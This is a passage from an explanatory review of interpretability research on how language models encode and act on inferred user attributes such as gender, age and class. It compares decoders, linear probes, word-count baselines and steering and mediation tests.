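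The researchers then train a decoder, which starts as a copy of the model under study, to read these beliefs from activations. They record the original model's activations while it reads a user's message, insert them into the copy in place of a row of question marks, and ask the copy something like "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They train it to give the answer that matches the original model's behaviour. Unlike a linear probe, which predicts one attribute, the decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

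For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used about 79,000 synthetic examples in which the system prompt revealed the attribute and the model's answer matched it. They took activations only from the user's message so that the decoder could not simply copy the attribute from the system prompt.

The most informative test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their gender and other attributes. The researchers asked Llama for a Wikipedia fact box about the user and, separately, for the user's obituary. They kept the conversations for which both implied the same gender. The decoder matched users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama's answers when the researchers asked it directly. The decoder matched the gender implied by the fact box and obituary 73% of the time.

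If both figures come from the same conversations, Llama assigned the wrong gender to at least 12% of these users. When it assigned the right gender, the two labels were the same, so the decoder matched both or neither. The 12-point difference can therefore only come from conversations in which Llama assigned the wrong gender.

The decoder also predicted Llama's beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. Choi and colleagues take this as a warning about the common practice of training probes on true labels to find out what a model believes. The warning is sensible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The probe read only the five tokens just before the reply, while the decoder read the user's last message and used a whole language model to interpret it.

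Asking the model cannot replace either method. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder recovered the user's true gender in 47% of the PRISM conversations. Asking Llama directly did so in 26% when it could answer freely and in 6% when it had to choose from a list. A model may decline to guess a user's gender when asked but still assume one when it writes the user's obituary. The researchers suspect that direct questioning may become less reliable as models become more capable.

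A decoder that can read a model's belief about the user does not always work for changing that belief. A decoder given activations from a single middle layer read user attributes about as well as one given activations from every layer. The researchers then adjusted the activations until each decoder gave a different answer about the user. The model's behaviour usually changed as intended with the all-layer decoder, but often barely changed with the single-layer one.

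As a further check, the researchers looked for individual neurons, units in the model's feed-forward layers, that influenced which country it assigned to a user. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the France neurons made Llama more likely to write "France" in the fact box. The decoder's answer shifted accordingly, even though the decoder had not been trained on such interventions.

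### Two readings of a weak probe

A probe tested against users' self-reported attributes can score low either because the model encodes little about the user or because what it encodes is false. Neplenbroek and colleagues used self-reports as labels, and concluded from their low scores that demographics are not clearly represented in the models' activations. But a probe that recovered a model's guesses perfectly would also score badly against those labels if many of the guesses were wrong.

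In another test, they asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, to guess seven attributes of the people in PRISM. Kimi did better than always choosing the most common category on only two, gender and English proficiency. For gender it scored 58.6 out of 100, while always choosing the most common category scored 49.8. It guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

These results suggest that a chatbot can't reliably infer who someone is from one conversation. They don't show how persistent a wrong inference is, or whether it affects the chatbot's answers.

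### Compressing a model's beliefs into 128 numbers

Holmov and colleagues developed a method called belief self-distillation, which uses the model's own answers as labels. Their experiment did not use users' true attributes at all. The method trains a single representation that researchers can both read and change. It covers 13 attributes, of which five are demographic or political (gender, continent, education, income and political orientation) and eight concern the interaction, including the user's emotional state and trust in AI.

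The researchers first give the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the wording and the order of the options, since models tend to favour certain positions in a list, and average the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. For income, the resulting list of probabilities, b, might be 70% middle, 20% low and 10% high.

Next they take two identical copies of the model. The first, the teacher, reads the conversation. From its last token, at one chosen layer, the researchers take the activation h, which has 4,096 numbers, and multiply it by a matrix A to get a much shorter list:

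v = A·h

This list, v, has 128 numbers. The second copy, the student, sees only a question about the user and none of the conversation. Another matrix, B, turns v back into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers add to the student's activation at the same layer:

new student activation = student activation + B·v

The student then answers the question, giving its own probabilities b̂. Training leaves both copies of the model unchanged and adjusts only A and B, to make the student's probabilities as close as possible to b. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

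D = Σ b × ln(b / b̂)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the original model gives "male" 80% and "female" 20% while the student gives each 50%, D is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. The student is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

The training data were about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. On held-out conversations, probes using the 128 numbers recovered Llama-3.1-8B's beliefs almost as well as probes using all 4,096 (macro F1 of 0.67 versus 0.70). Random vectors gave 0.32.

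To change the model's belief about a user, such as from male to female, the researchers took the average v for users the model took to be women and subtracted the average for those it took to be men. They added this difference through B while the model answered questions about a user. For ordinary steering, they calculated the difference from the full activations instead. The table shows how often each method changed the model's answer.

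| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through the 128 numbers | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Ordinary steering | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Random direction | 13% | 27% | 15% |

The advantage is large in Llama and smaller in Qwen. Much of it depends on where B writes the information. When the researchers kept v but replaced B with a random matrix, steering became less effective for 85 of 86 pairs of attribute values in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

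The comparison was not quite even, though, because training adjusted B specifically to change answers to multiple-choice questions about users, and the test counted changes in answers to such questions. Ordinary steering had no such training. The researchers also give free-form examples in which the same intervention changes a film recommendation or the main character of a story, but the 78% doesn't apply to these illustrations. They also report that a model's beliefs about a user's intentions can influence whether it refuses a request.

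The interventions were not very selective either. When the researchers changed Llama's estimate of one user attribute, 37% of its answers about the other 12 changed as well, a higher rate than ordinary steering achieved for the attribute it targeted. Some of these changes may reflect real links between the estimates. A model that starts to classify a user as poor, for example, might reasonably lower its estimate of their education. But a developer who wanted to correct only how the model classifies a user's gender could not assume that its other estimates would stay the same.

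### Stated attributes and natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on prompts in which users state their attributes can read a model's beliefs about the user in natural conversations. They made 15,000 short prompts that put a sentence such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, and trained probes on the model's activations. The probes for Llama reached a macro F1 of 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind. Their score fell to 0.43 on natural conversations, measured against the model's beliefs, where guessing would give about 0.34 on average.

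Probes trained on natural conversations generalized much better, scoring 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the prompts with stated attributes. Holmov and colleagues suggest that an explicit statement may produce a different representation of the user than ordinary conversation does.

Part of the drop has a simpler explanation. The researchers used only four phrasings for each attribute value and held out some of the tasks but none of the phrasings. The probes had seen every test statement during training, so they could reach 0.99 by recognising a few fixed sentences. Such a probe would be useless in a conversation without those sentences, regardless of what the model encoded.

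The probe's target also changed, from what the user had stated in the short prompts to the model's best guess in natural conversations, often about something the user had barely hinted at. A probe might detect poverty perfectly when users state it, but have nothing to detect when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used more varied statements, and their probes also worked on names and occupations. But their messages were short and synthetic, and the researchers leave open whether the findings extend to real users. Chen and colleagues' findings, which come from role-played conversations, may not extend to real users either, although their probe worked on Reddit comments.

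### The default user

A model's answers about a user can come from a default rather than from anything the user has said. Holmov and colleagues found that the 128-number vectors for different conversations were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their common centre. When they applied their probes to that centre, the result for all three models was a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though only "well-intentioned" came with high confidence. The researchers think this default partly reflects the conversations they used.

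*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern in a replication of Chen and colleagues' gender probe. For a neutral message, the probe gave a 0.94 probability that the user was male. Adding "dad of three" raised it to 0.996, while adding "mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50. Both phrases moved the probe's score by the same amount before the sigmoid function (σ) converted it to a probability. The neutral message scored about 2.75, and "dad of three" added 2.75, which made 5.5. "Mum of three" subtracted 2.75, but the neutral score was so far towards male that this only brought it to zero, which is a probability of 0.50.

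That starting point might come from the probe rather than the model. A probe's constant b depends on its training examples, and a probe trained only on men and women has no examples of messages that give no clue to the user's gender. The zero point of the political probes was uncertain for a similar reason. But Kimi's excess of "male" guesses and the default in Holmov and colleagues' study both come from models' own answers, which suggests that some of the bias is in the models themselves.

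A model's default assumption about the user can also depend on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, so they rejected that prompt as a measure of belief. They found no prompts without a heavy bias for the other attributes or for the larger Llama. A "revealed belief" therefore depends partly on how researchers elicit it, and a claim about a model's beliefs is more convincing when several unrelated questions lead to the same answer.

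Choi and colleagues corrected for the model's default assumptions about users when preparing their synthetic data. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without any information about the user, and kept an example only if the information made the right attribute more likely. Without this step, a model that assumes everyone is American would seem to have identified every American user.

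In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measure how demographic cues in a conversation change a model's activations. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues such as foods, hobbies or cultural references associated with a demographic group, and one with neutral details instead. Both ended with a request for five films. They then subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the version with cues, which removes the model's default assumptions and leaves the effect of the cues. In several conditions, the larger this difference was, the more the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87 across the 50 pairs.

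Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the film recommendations in all five models tested, while cues associated with White users changed them in none. We would expect this if the models already treat an unidentified user as White, but the cues for White users may also have been weaker or less relevant to films.

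## Whether a probe detects the person or only the wording

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, recovered the age, gender, education and class of role-played users from a chatbot's activations with 91% to 98% accuracy. Suppose one of these users, a grandmother, asks how to stretch her pension to cover presents for her grandchildren. A probe that classifies her as over 64 may have found the model's estimate of her age. But the activations also preserve much of her wording, because the answer depends on it, and the probe may have detected only the words "pension" and "grandchildren". In that case, a program that counted words could do equally well.

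A chatbot has only the user's words to go on, so its activations can't contain more information about her age than her message does. But the model can combine faint hints in the message or draw on something it learned in training, such as that Siobhan is a woman's name. A probe's score is evidence that the model does this only to the extent that the probe outperforms a simple classifier trained on the wording of the same examples.

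That simple classifier is usually a word counter. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one, which turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number records how often the word occurs in the text, scaled down if the word is found in most texts. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, just as a linear probe learns a weight for each entry of an activation. A word counter can perform nearly as well as a probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), one reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 at detecting answers that pandered to the user, 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes.

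### Random labels and added information

An older safeguard addresses a different worry, that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

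selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which used random labels. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised almost any labelling of the words.

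Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe.

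A more basic problem with user attributes is that they can correlate with particular words. If every older user in a dataset mentions grandchildren, a linear probe for age will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high, but a word counter would do just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but here they might encode only the word "grandchildren".

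Conditional probing deals with wording directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline, such as fixed word vectors, and another on the baseline and the activations together:

gain = score with baseline and activations − score with baseline alone

Activations can add information to word counts even when they classify users less accurately on their own. Suppose word counts classify 80 of 100 users correctly and activations classify 78. A probe given both might get 90 right, because the activations help with users whom the word counts misclassify. Hewitt and colleagues found a real case of this kind in the language model RoBERTa. The information about parts of speech that its later layers seemed to lose was only what the fixed word vectors already provided.

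### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.05 means one thing if the baseline leaves 0.06 to be gained and another if it leaves 0.50. Garg therefore adds an upper limit. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a declared set of simple inputs, such as counts of words and short strings of letters. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

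normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three scores are accuracies when the target is a category and shares of variance explained when it is a quantity. For a quantity, the floor is therefore the share of the target's variance that the simple inputs explain.

If the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.96 over a floor of 0.95 recovers 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, of the headroom. One that scores 0.80 over a floor of 0.50 recovers 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The second probe makes five times as many mistakes, but it is much better evidence that the model adds something to the wording.

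Headroom can disappear when users reveal either too much or too little about themselves. If they say outright that they are poor, the floor rises towards the ceiling because there is nothing left to infer. When they only ask for help with a spreadsheet, the text reveals so little that the ceiling drops close to the floor.

A falling ceiling can make a model look worse than it is. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When he switched to noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain from adding the activations roughly halved. Something similar could happen when researchers move from role-played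 users to real ones, who reveal less about themselves.

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for probes of large language models. Garg sets it to 1, which understates the normalised score if the true ceiling is lower. His floors may be too low, because a better text classifier might learn more from the same wording, and that would overstate the score. He therefore treats the results as approximate. The next table gives four of them. The two for places are measured as variance explained, and the other two as accuracy.

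| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| "My piece" or "your piece" in Othello | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The baseline for places uses only the spelling of their names. Spelling is enough to explain the result for New York, where many names include a borough or a street number, but not the result for the world. The Othello baseline uses who placed each piece but leaves out the rule that later moves can flip it, so the probe's better performance shows that the model tracks the flips. Several well-known claims about what models represent therefore pass this test.

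### The user-attribute probes reconsidered

Chen and colleagues' probes do not pass it. Garg trained a word counter on the conversations they released, using single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four letters. (Only the reading probes used an added prompt about the user.)

| Attribute | Word counter | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counter, trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's |
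|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Class | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the word counter's margin of error, and every control probe scores below it. Garg relies on the comparison of raw scores because the headroom is so small that a difference of one or two points greatly changes the normalised score.

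The wording reveals so much because the researchers told a language model to play a user of a given gender and to "make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." A word counter given only the user's side of the conversation still scored 0.91 to 0.98, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote.

Some of those clues may have little to do with the attributes. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the users' ages, its guesses matched the assigned age group in only 88% of conversations, ten points below the word counter. Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn how the generating model separated those two groups, or which stock phrases it used when writing as a teenager, but neither would help much in recognising a real teenager.

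The last column of the table shows how a word counter trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 did on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. It scored 0.76 to 0.90, and Garg concludes that part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's style. That is plausible for age and class. For gender, though, a word counter trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored only 0.77, so most of the drop probably has another cause, such as weaker clues to gender in those conversations. Garg does not report how the activation probes do on the same test, which is the more important comparison. If they stayed near 0.94 for gender while the word counter fell to 0.76, that would be good evidence of a user model.

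Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But the reading probes used the last token of an added sentence of the form "I think the gender of this user is". That token is the same in every conversation, so it holds no information about the user until attention heads bring some in from earlier tokens. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the heads brought in only the user's words.

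Garg concludes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out that the model internally represents the user's attributes". They cannot rule it out because a friend who read the grandmother's message would also rely on the word "grandchildren", and where the clues are this obvious, a good user model and a word counter will give the same answers. The reanalysis also does not affect the steering results. In those experiments, the control probes, which all scored below the word counter, changed the chatbot's answers more reliably than the reading probes did.

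### Emojis, husbands and film profiles

Another approach is to change the wording slightly and measure how much the probe's output changes. *What gives you away* took 48 everyday messages and edited one feature at a time, which gave 520 pairs. Llama 3.2 3B processed both messages in each pair while probes estimated the user's gender, age, education, class and mood.

Adding one emoji had the largest effect, moving the gender score, before conversion to a probability, by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. It changed the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Placing the emoji in the middle of the message preserved 89% of the effect on gender and class, so its closeness to the token the probe reads was not the main cause.

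The average effect is still modest. An average emoji would lower the probability of "male" for a neutral message from 0.94 to about 0.89. The phrase "mum of three" moves the score more than four times as far. The post's main illustration, a question about staying calm during turbulence, went from 0.88 male to 0.90 female after one emoji, a log-odds shift of about 4.2, or nearly seven times the average.

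Among the other edits, luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted class in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. More complex grammar raised the estimate of the user's education, while British spelling had almost no effect on any attribute.

None of this proves that the probes detect only wording. If women use more emojis than men, an emoji is a reasonable clue to the person's gender. A more informative test uses phrases in which a word's associations conflict with what it implies about the user. "My husband and I" usually comes from a woman, yet the probe gave a higher probability of "male" for it (0.97) than for "My wife and I" (0.95) or a neutral message (0.94). It did classify the writer of "I have a husband" as female. Mentioning a brother or sister also pulled the estimate towards that relative's gender. The probe evidently responds in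 part to gendered words, whoever they describe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti designed their examples with neighbours to prevent this mistake. Similarly, the mood probe only partly separated the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation.

Probes retrained on three larger models showed nearly the same pattern of sensitivities, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The models may make similar inferences about people, or the probes may have picked up the same verbal clues, if they all learned from the same role-played conversations. Training a word-count classifier on those conversations and running it on the 520 pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

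*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) checked whether a model's apparent representation of its users matched the users themselves. In the system studied, one language model summarises a person's film reviews as a short profile, and a second uses the profile to predict how that person would rate other films. The profiles formed well-separated groups on a map of the second model's activations, and these looked like groups of people with similar tastes.

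The researchers then labelled 1,500 users by the genre that dominated their actual reviews. Every group had roughly the same mix of tastes, with romance fans making up 46% to 59%. Agreement between the groups and the genres was 0.0008, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A linear probe identified a user's main genre correctly 44.9% of the time, while always answering "romance" would have been correct 53.0% of the time. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that the model had grouped the profiles by their language.

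The study measured neither a floor nor a ceiling for the profiles, so the model may not be the cause of the failure. If the summaries left out people's favourite genres, no reader could have worked out what those genres were. But the neat groups on the map were clearly not evidence that the model had sorted people by taste.

### Tests that a word counter should fail

One way to answer the objection is to train a probe on one kind of wording and test it on another. A word counter learns which words go with which labels, so it should fail when the words change. In Garg's table, the word counter trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than guessing on the translations, while the probe was 97% accurate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics also did significantly worse than the activation probe when both were trained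 on synthetic conversations and tested on separate evaluation datasets.

A transfer test can also expose a bad probe. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth of a sentence about the same two numbers, so a word counter trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong. A probe on Llama-2-13B got 7% of them right, which suggests that it had learned a similar rule. A probe on Llama-2-70B got 55% right.

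Chen and colleagues' gender probe passed a test of this kind when it classified Reddit comments with 89.5% accuracy, but we need to know how well a word-count classifier trained on the same role-played conversations would have classified those comments. The word-count classifier scored 0.76 when only the generating model changed, so the probe may really be better.

Indirect clues are a stronger test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on users who stated their gender, then tested them on names and occupations. A word counter that has learned only from statements such as "I'm a woman" has no basis for classifying a user named Siobhan or a user who works as a nurse, so its accuracy should be close to chance. The probes' success must therefore come largely from the model's own associations, though these may be tied to the word rather than to the user.

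Probes do much worse on natural conversations, where speakers haven't been instructed to reveal an attribute. These conversations are the right test for a probe meant for real users, provided that a word-counting classifier is tested on them too.

### The sentiment and political probes by the same standard

Researchers have measured how much a probe can learn about sentiment from words alone, at least in older models. For film reviews, Hewitt and colleagues used a baseline that averaged the fixed vectors for a review's words, ignoring word order. The two later layers of ELMo added 0.17 and 0.13 bits of information beyond this baseline about whether a review was favourable, out of a maximum of one bit. These activations therefore contained information about sentiment that a linear classifier could not get from the averaged word vectors.

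Tigges and colleagues report no such baseline for their sentiment direction, but a word counter would do poorly on their tests. They derived the direction from a few dozen adjectives, and it also influenced the model's answers about real reviews that contained many other words. The direction responded to negation as well, whereas a word counter gives "doubt" the same weight in "I doubt it" and "Don't doubt it". A formal test could use pairs of reviews that contain the same words in a different order and have opposite meanings. A word counter would give both reviews the same score, so any accuracy above chance would count as a pass.

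The classifier in *World Properties without World Models* separated emotions well using only averaged word vectors, so an emotion probe trained on similar stories would need to do clearly better to show that it detects more than wording. The Tylenol messages are a better test of Claude's emotion vectors because only the dose changes, and emotional stories would give a word-counting classifier no basis for scoring 8,000 as more alarming than 1,000. The failed probe for lasting emotion shows the risk of relying on held-out accuracy alone.

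In Kim and colleagues' political study, only the politician's name varies between prompts, so the wording baseline is how well the spelling of a name predicts the politician's score. The study doesn't report this baseline, and its test with shuffled scores can't replace it, because shuffling also destroys any link between names and politics. The baseline is probably low but above zero, since first names indicate gender and most of the women in that Congress were Democrats. To show that they detect more than wording, the probes would have to beat a classifier trained on the letters of the names, preferably within each party. Their success with news outlets suggests that they would, because the spelling of politicians' names offers little help in ranking newspapers.

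Tweets contain far more political vocabulary than names do, so a word counter's accuracy matters most as a baseline for *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam did not measure it, but a simple test would be to train a word counter on the same tweets as the probe and test both on politicians whose tweets were left out of training.

If the word counter reached an AUC of 0.90 and the probe kept its 0.935, the probe would close about a third of the gap between the word counter and a perfect score. If the word counter reached 0.93, the probe would close 7% of the gap. The non-political forum posts that Lee, Kim and colleagues collected leave a probe much more room to improve on simpler methods, because conventional classifiers scored only about 0.6 on single posts. A probe score of 0.8 on those posts would be better evidence that a model infers people's politics than a score of 0.945 on politicians' tweets.

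## Whether the model acts on what it encodes

Information in a model's activations affects its answer only if later parts of the model use it. A probe might predict a grandmother's age from a chatbot's activations more accurately than any method based on word counts could, but the chatbot might still suggest the same presents to her as to a student with the same budget. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

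### Why decodable information can go unused

Every attention head and feed-forward layer reads the residual stream through fixed weights. If an activation consisted of two numbers, one for the kind of gift the user wants and one for the user's age, and the later layers multiplied the age by zero, a probe could read the age perfectly, but changing it would not affect the answer. Each layer also adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so an attribute that the model used early on can stay decodable in later layers after the model has stopped using it.

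*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but the effect of interventions was concentrated in a small part of the model and peaked at layer 5. Information can even reach the last layer without determining the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe on its last layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

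A probe's direction may also mix information the model uses with information it ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features. The features the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

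### What steering, ablation and mediation can prove

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether the output changes. If adding an "older user" direction makes a chatbot suggest large-print books, some later part of the model responds to that direction. But this doesn't show whether an older user's message moves the activations far enough along that direction to change the chatbot's suggestions.

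Ablation tests whether the output depends on the direction. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues (2021) with using controlled removal to separate information that a probe can decode from information that affects behaviour. If the suggestions for the grandmother stay the same after ablation, the model did not need that direction to produce them.

Mediation analysis tests whether a cue in the input changes the answer through the model's representation. Suppose a chatbot suggests wedding presents averaging $50 to a user who has mentioned a bicycle, and $110 to one who has mentioned a yacht. A researcher copies the part of the activation that encodes wealth from the yacht conversation into the bicycle conversation, and the average rises to $95.

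total effect = 110 − 50 = 60

indirect effect = 95 − 50 = 45

The representation of wealth therefore accounts for 75% of the effect. The rest comes from other routes, such as a direct association between yachts and expensive things. Unlike ordinary steering, this test changes the representation by the same amount as the cue did.

The researcher can also run the test in reverse, keeping the yacht but resetting the wealth component to its value in the bicycle conversation. The two tests can give different results. If the model stores its estimate of wealth in two places and either copy alone can produce the whole effect, inserting one copy is enough, but resetting one changes nothing because the other remains.

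*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) covers a different subject, but it is an example of full evidence that a model acts on what it encodes. It steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence and measured how often the model declined to answer. Shifts in the model's confidence in the available options accounted for 71% of steering's effect, after controlling for question difficulty.

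### How these tests can mislead

Strong steering can produce activations that the model never computes in ordinary use. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which way the model had been steered agreed that steering it between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. Such output shows that the steering direction is related to anger, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to an ordinary angry message.

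Steering can also change behaviour the researcher did not mean to affect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering against it reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30% under neutral phrasing, but by only 3% under the casual phrasing from which the direction was derived. Holmov and colleagues' user vector also changed answers about attributes they had not targeted.

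A failed ablation is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information along another direction, or later layers may rebuild it. Either could explain Tam's uneven results when she ablated partisanship. A successful ablation can mislead too, since removing any large part of an activation may change the answer.

Both steering and ablation therefore need a comparison with other directions. *SteerCheck* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. The first is a completely random direction that matches the real one only in length. It is easy to beat because most such directions point where the activations hardly vary. The second, a stricter control, is a random mixture of the eight main directions along which activations vary. The third uses the original pairs of examples and the original method, but randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as having the attribute. The resulting direction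 can still point partly the same way as the real one, which complicates the comparison.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared learned directions in 109 steering settings with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions scaled to disrupt unrelated answers as much as the learned directions did. The learned directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shift from each control was near zero.

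### From a cue to a list of films

Yan and colleagues come closest to tracing a user's cue through a model to its answer. Their matched conversations ended with a request for five films. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote a neutral version and nine versions with cues that the user was Black, Asian or White, a man or a woman, or a child, adolescent, adult or older adult. In those nine versions, each of the user's five turns contained one cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, and none named the group.

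To measure the change in the answers, the researchers compared the meaning of the recommended films' plot summaries and had GPT-4o tag each film as associated with a group or neutral. A human independently tagged 90 of the films and agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

Cues changed the recommendations in seven of the nine conditions for Llama-3-8B, six for Mistral-7B, four for Qwen3-8B, and seven each for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. The criterion was a little lenient because a condition counted if either measure passed a 5% significance test, with no correction for the number of tests. Nearly one condition per model could therefore pass by chance. Chance cannot explain the results for Black users and for children, whose cues changed recommendations in all five models. The cues for White users changed them in none, and those for adults only in Qwen3-14B and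 Phi-4.

To measure the change inside the model, the researchers compared activations at the last token of the request:

internal difference = length of (cued activation − neutral activation) / length of activation for the request alone

Where the cues changed the answers most, this number also tended to predict which conversations would change most. Across the five models, its correlation with the change in plot summaries ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 for the cues for Black users and from 0.39 to 0.71 for the cues for children. The highest correlation was 0.87, for the cues for Asian users in Llama. The correlation for the cues for White users never exceeded 0.34.

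The size of a difference does not show what caused it. A user who talks at length about Kwanzaa hints at their race but also changes the topic, and either could lead a model to suggest different films. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the models infer a demographic identity.

They used a form of mediation analysis to choose the layers for this measurement. They ran a model on the neutral conversation, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the one from the cued conversation, and compared the resulting probabilities for the first token of the answer:

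share recovered = 1 − distance(patched, cued) / distance(neutral, cued)

The share is 1 if the swap makes the model's probabilities identical to those after the cued conversation. At the last layer it has to be 1, because the model computes the next token from that activation alone. The swap also transfers everything else that differs between the two conversations, so it can help locate an effect but cannot show that information about race or age causes it.

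### Two cues at once

In another experiment, the user's four turns contained two cues for one attribute and two for another, such as race and gender. The researchers compared these conversations with ones in which neutral details replaced one of the two sets of cues. The combined cues changed the plot summaries by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

The cues combined more simply in the models' activations. A weighted sum of the two separate activation differences reconstructed the combined difference with an average fit of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. The better of the two alone gave a fit of 0.44. In Llama, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80, not far below the weight of 1 that exact addition would give each.

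Part of the shortfall in the answers may come from measuring the distance between plot summaries. Even an irrelevant change of wording can alter a list of films, so two neutral conversations would also produce some distance. If this accounts for 0.1 and each cue adds another 0.1, the separate distances are 0.2 each and sum to 0.4, while the combined distance is 0.3. That is a 25% shortfall, even though the effects of the cues add up exactly. When the researchers used the share of tagged films and allowed for the neutral answer, they found almost no departure from addition.

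One exception was in Llama, where cues for a Black rather than a White user raised the share of race-tagged films by 26 percentage points if the other cues suggested a woman, but by only 10 points if they suggested a man. Across the five models, only 12 of 405 such comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

### Removing a cue's direction

Yan and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of one cue while leaving the other in place. They averaged the activation differences for an attribute across conversations to get a direction v of length 1, and changed the activations in a few layers while the model wrote its answer:

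new activation = h − α × (v·h) × v

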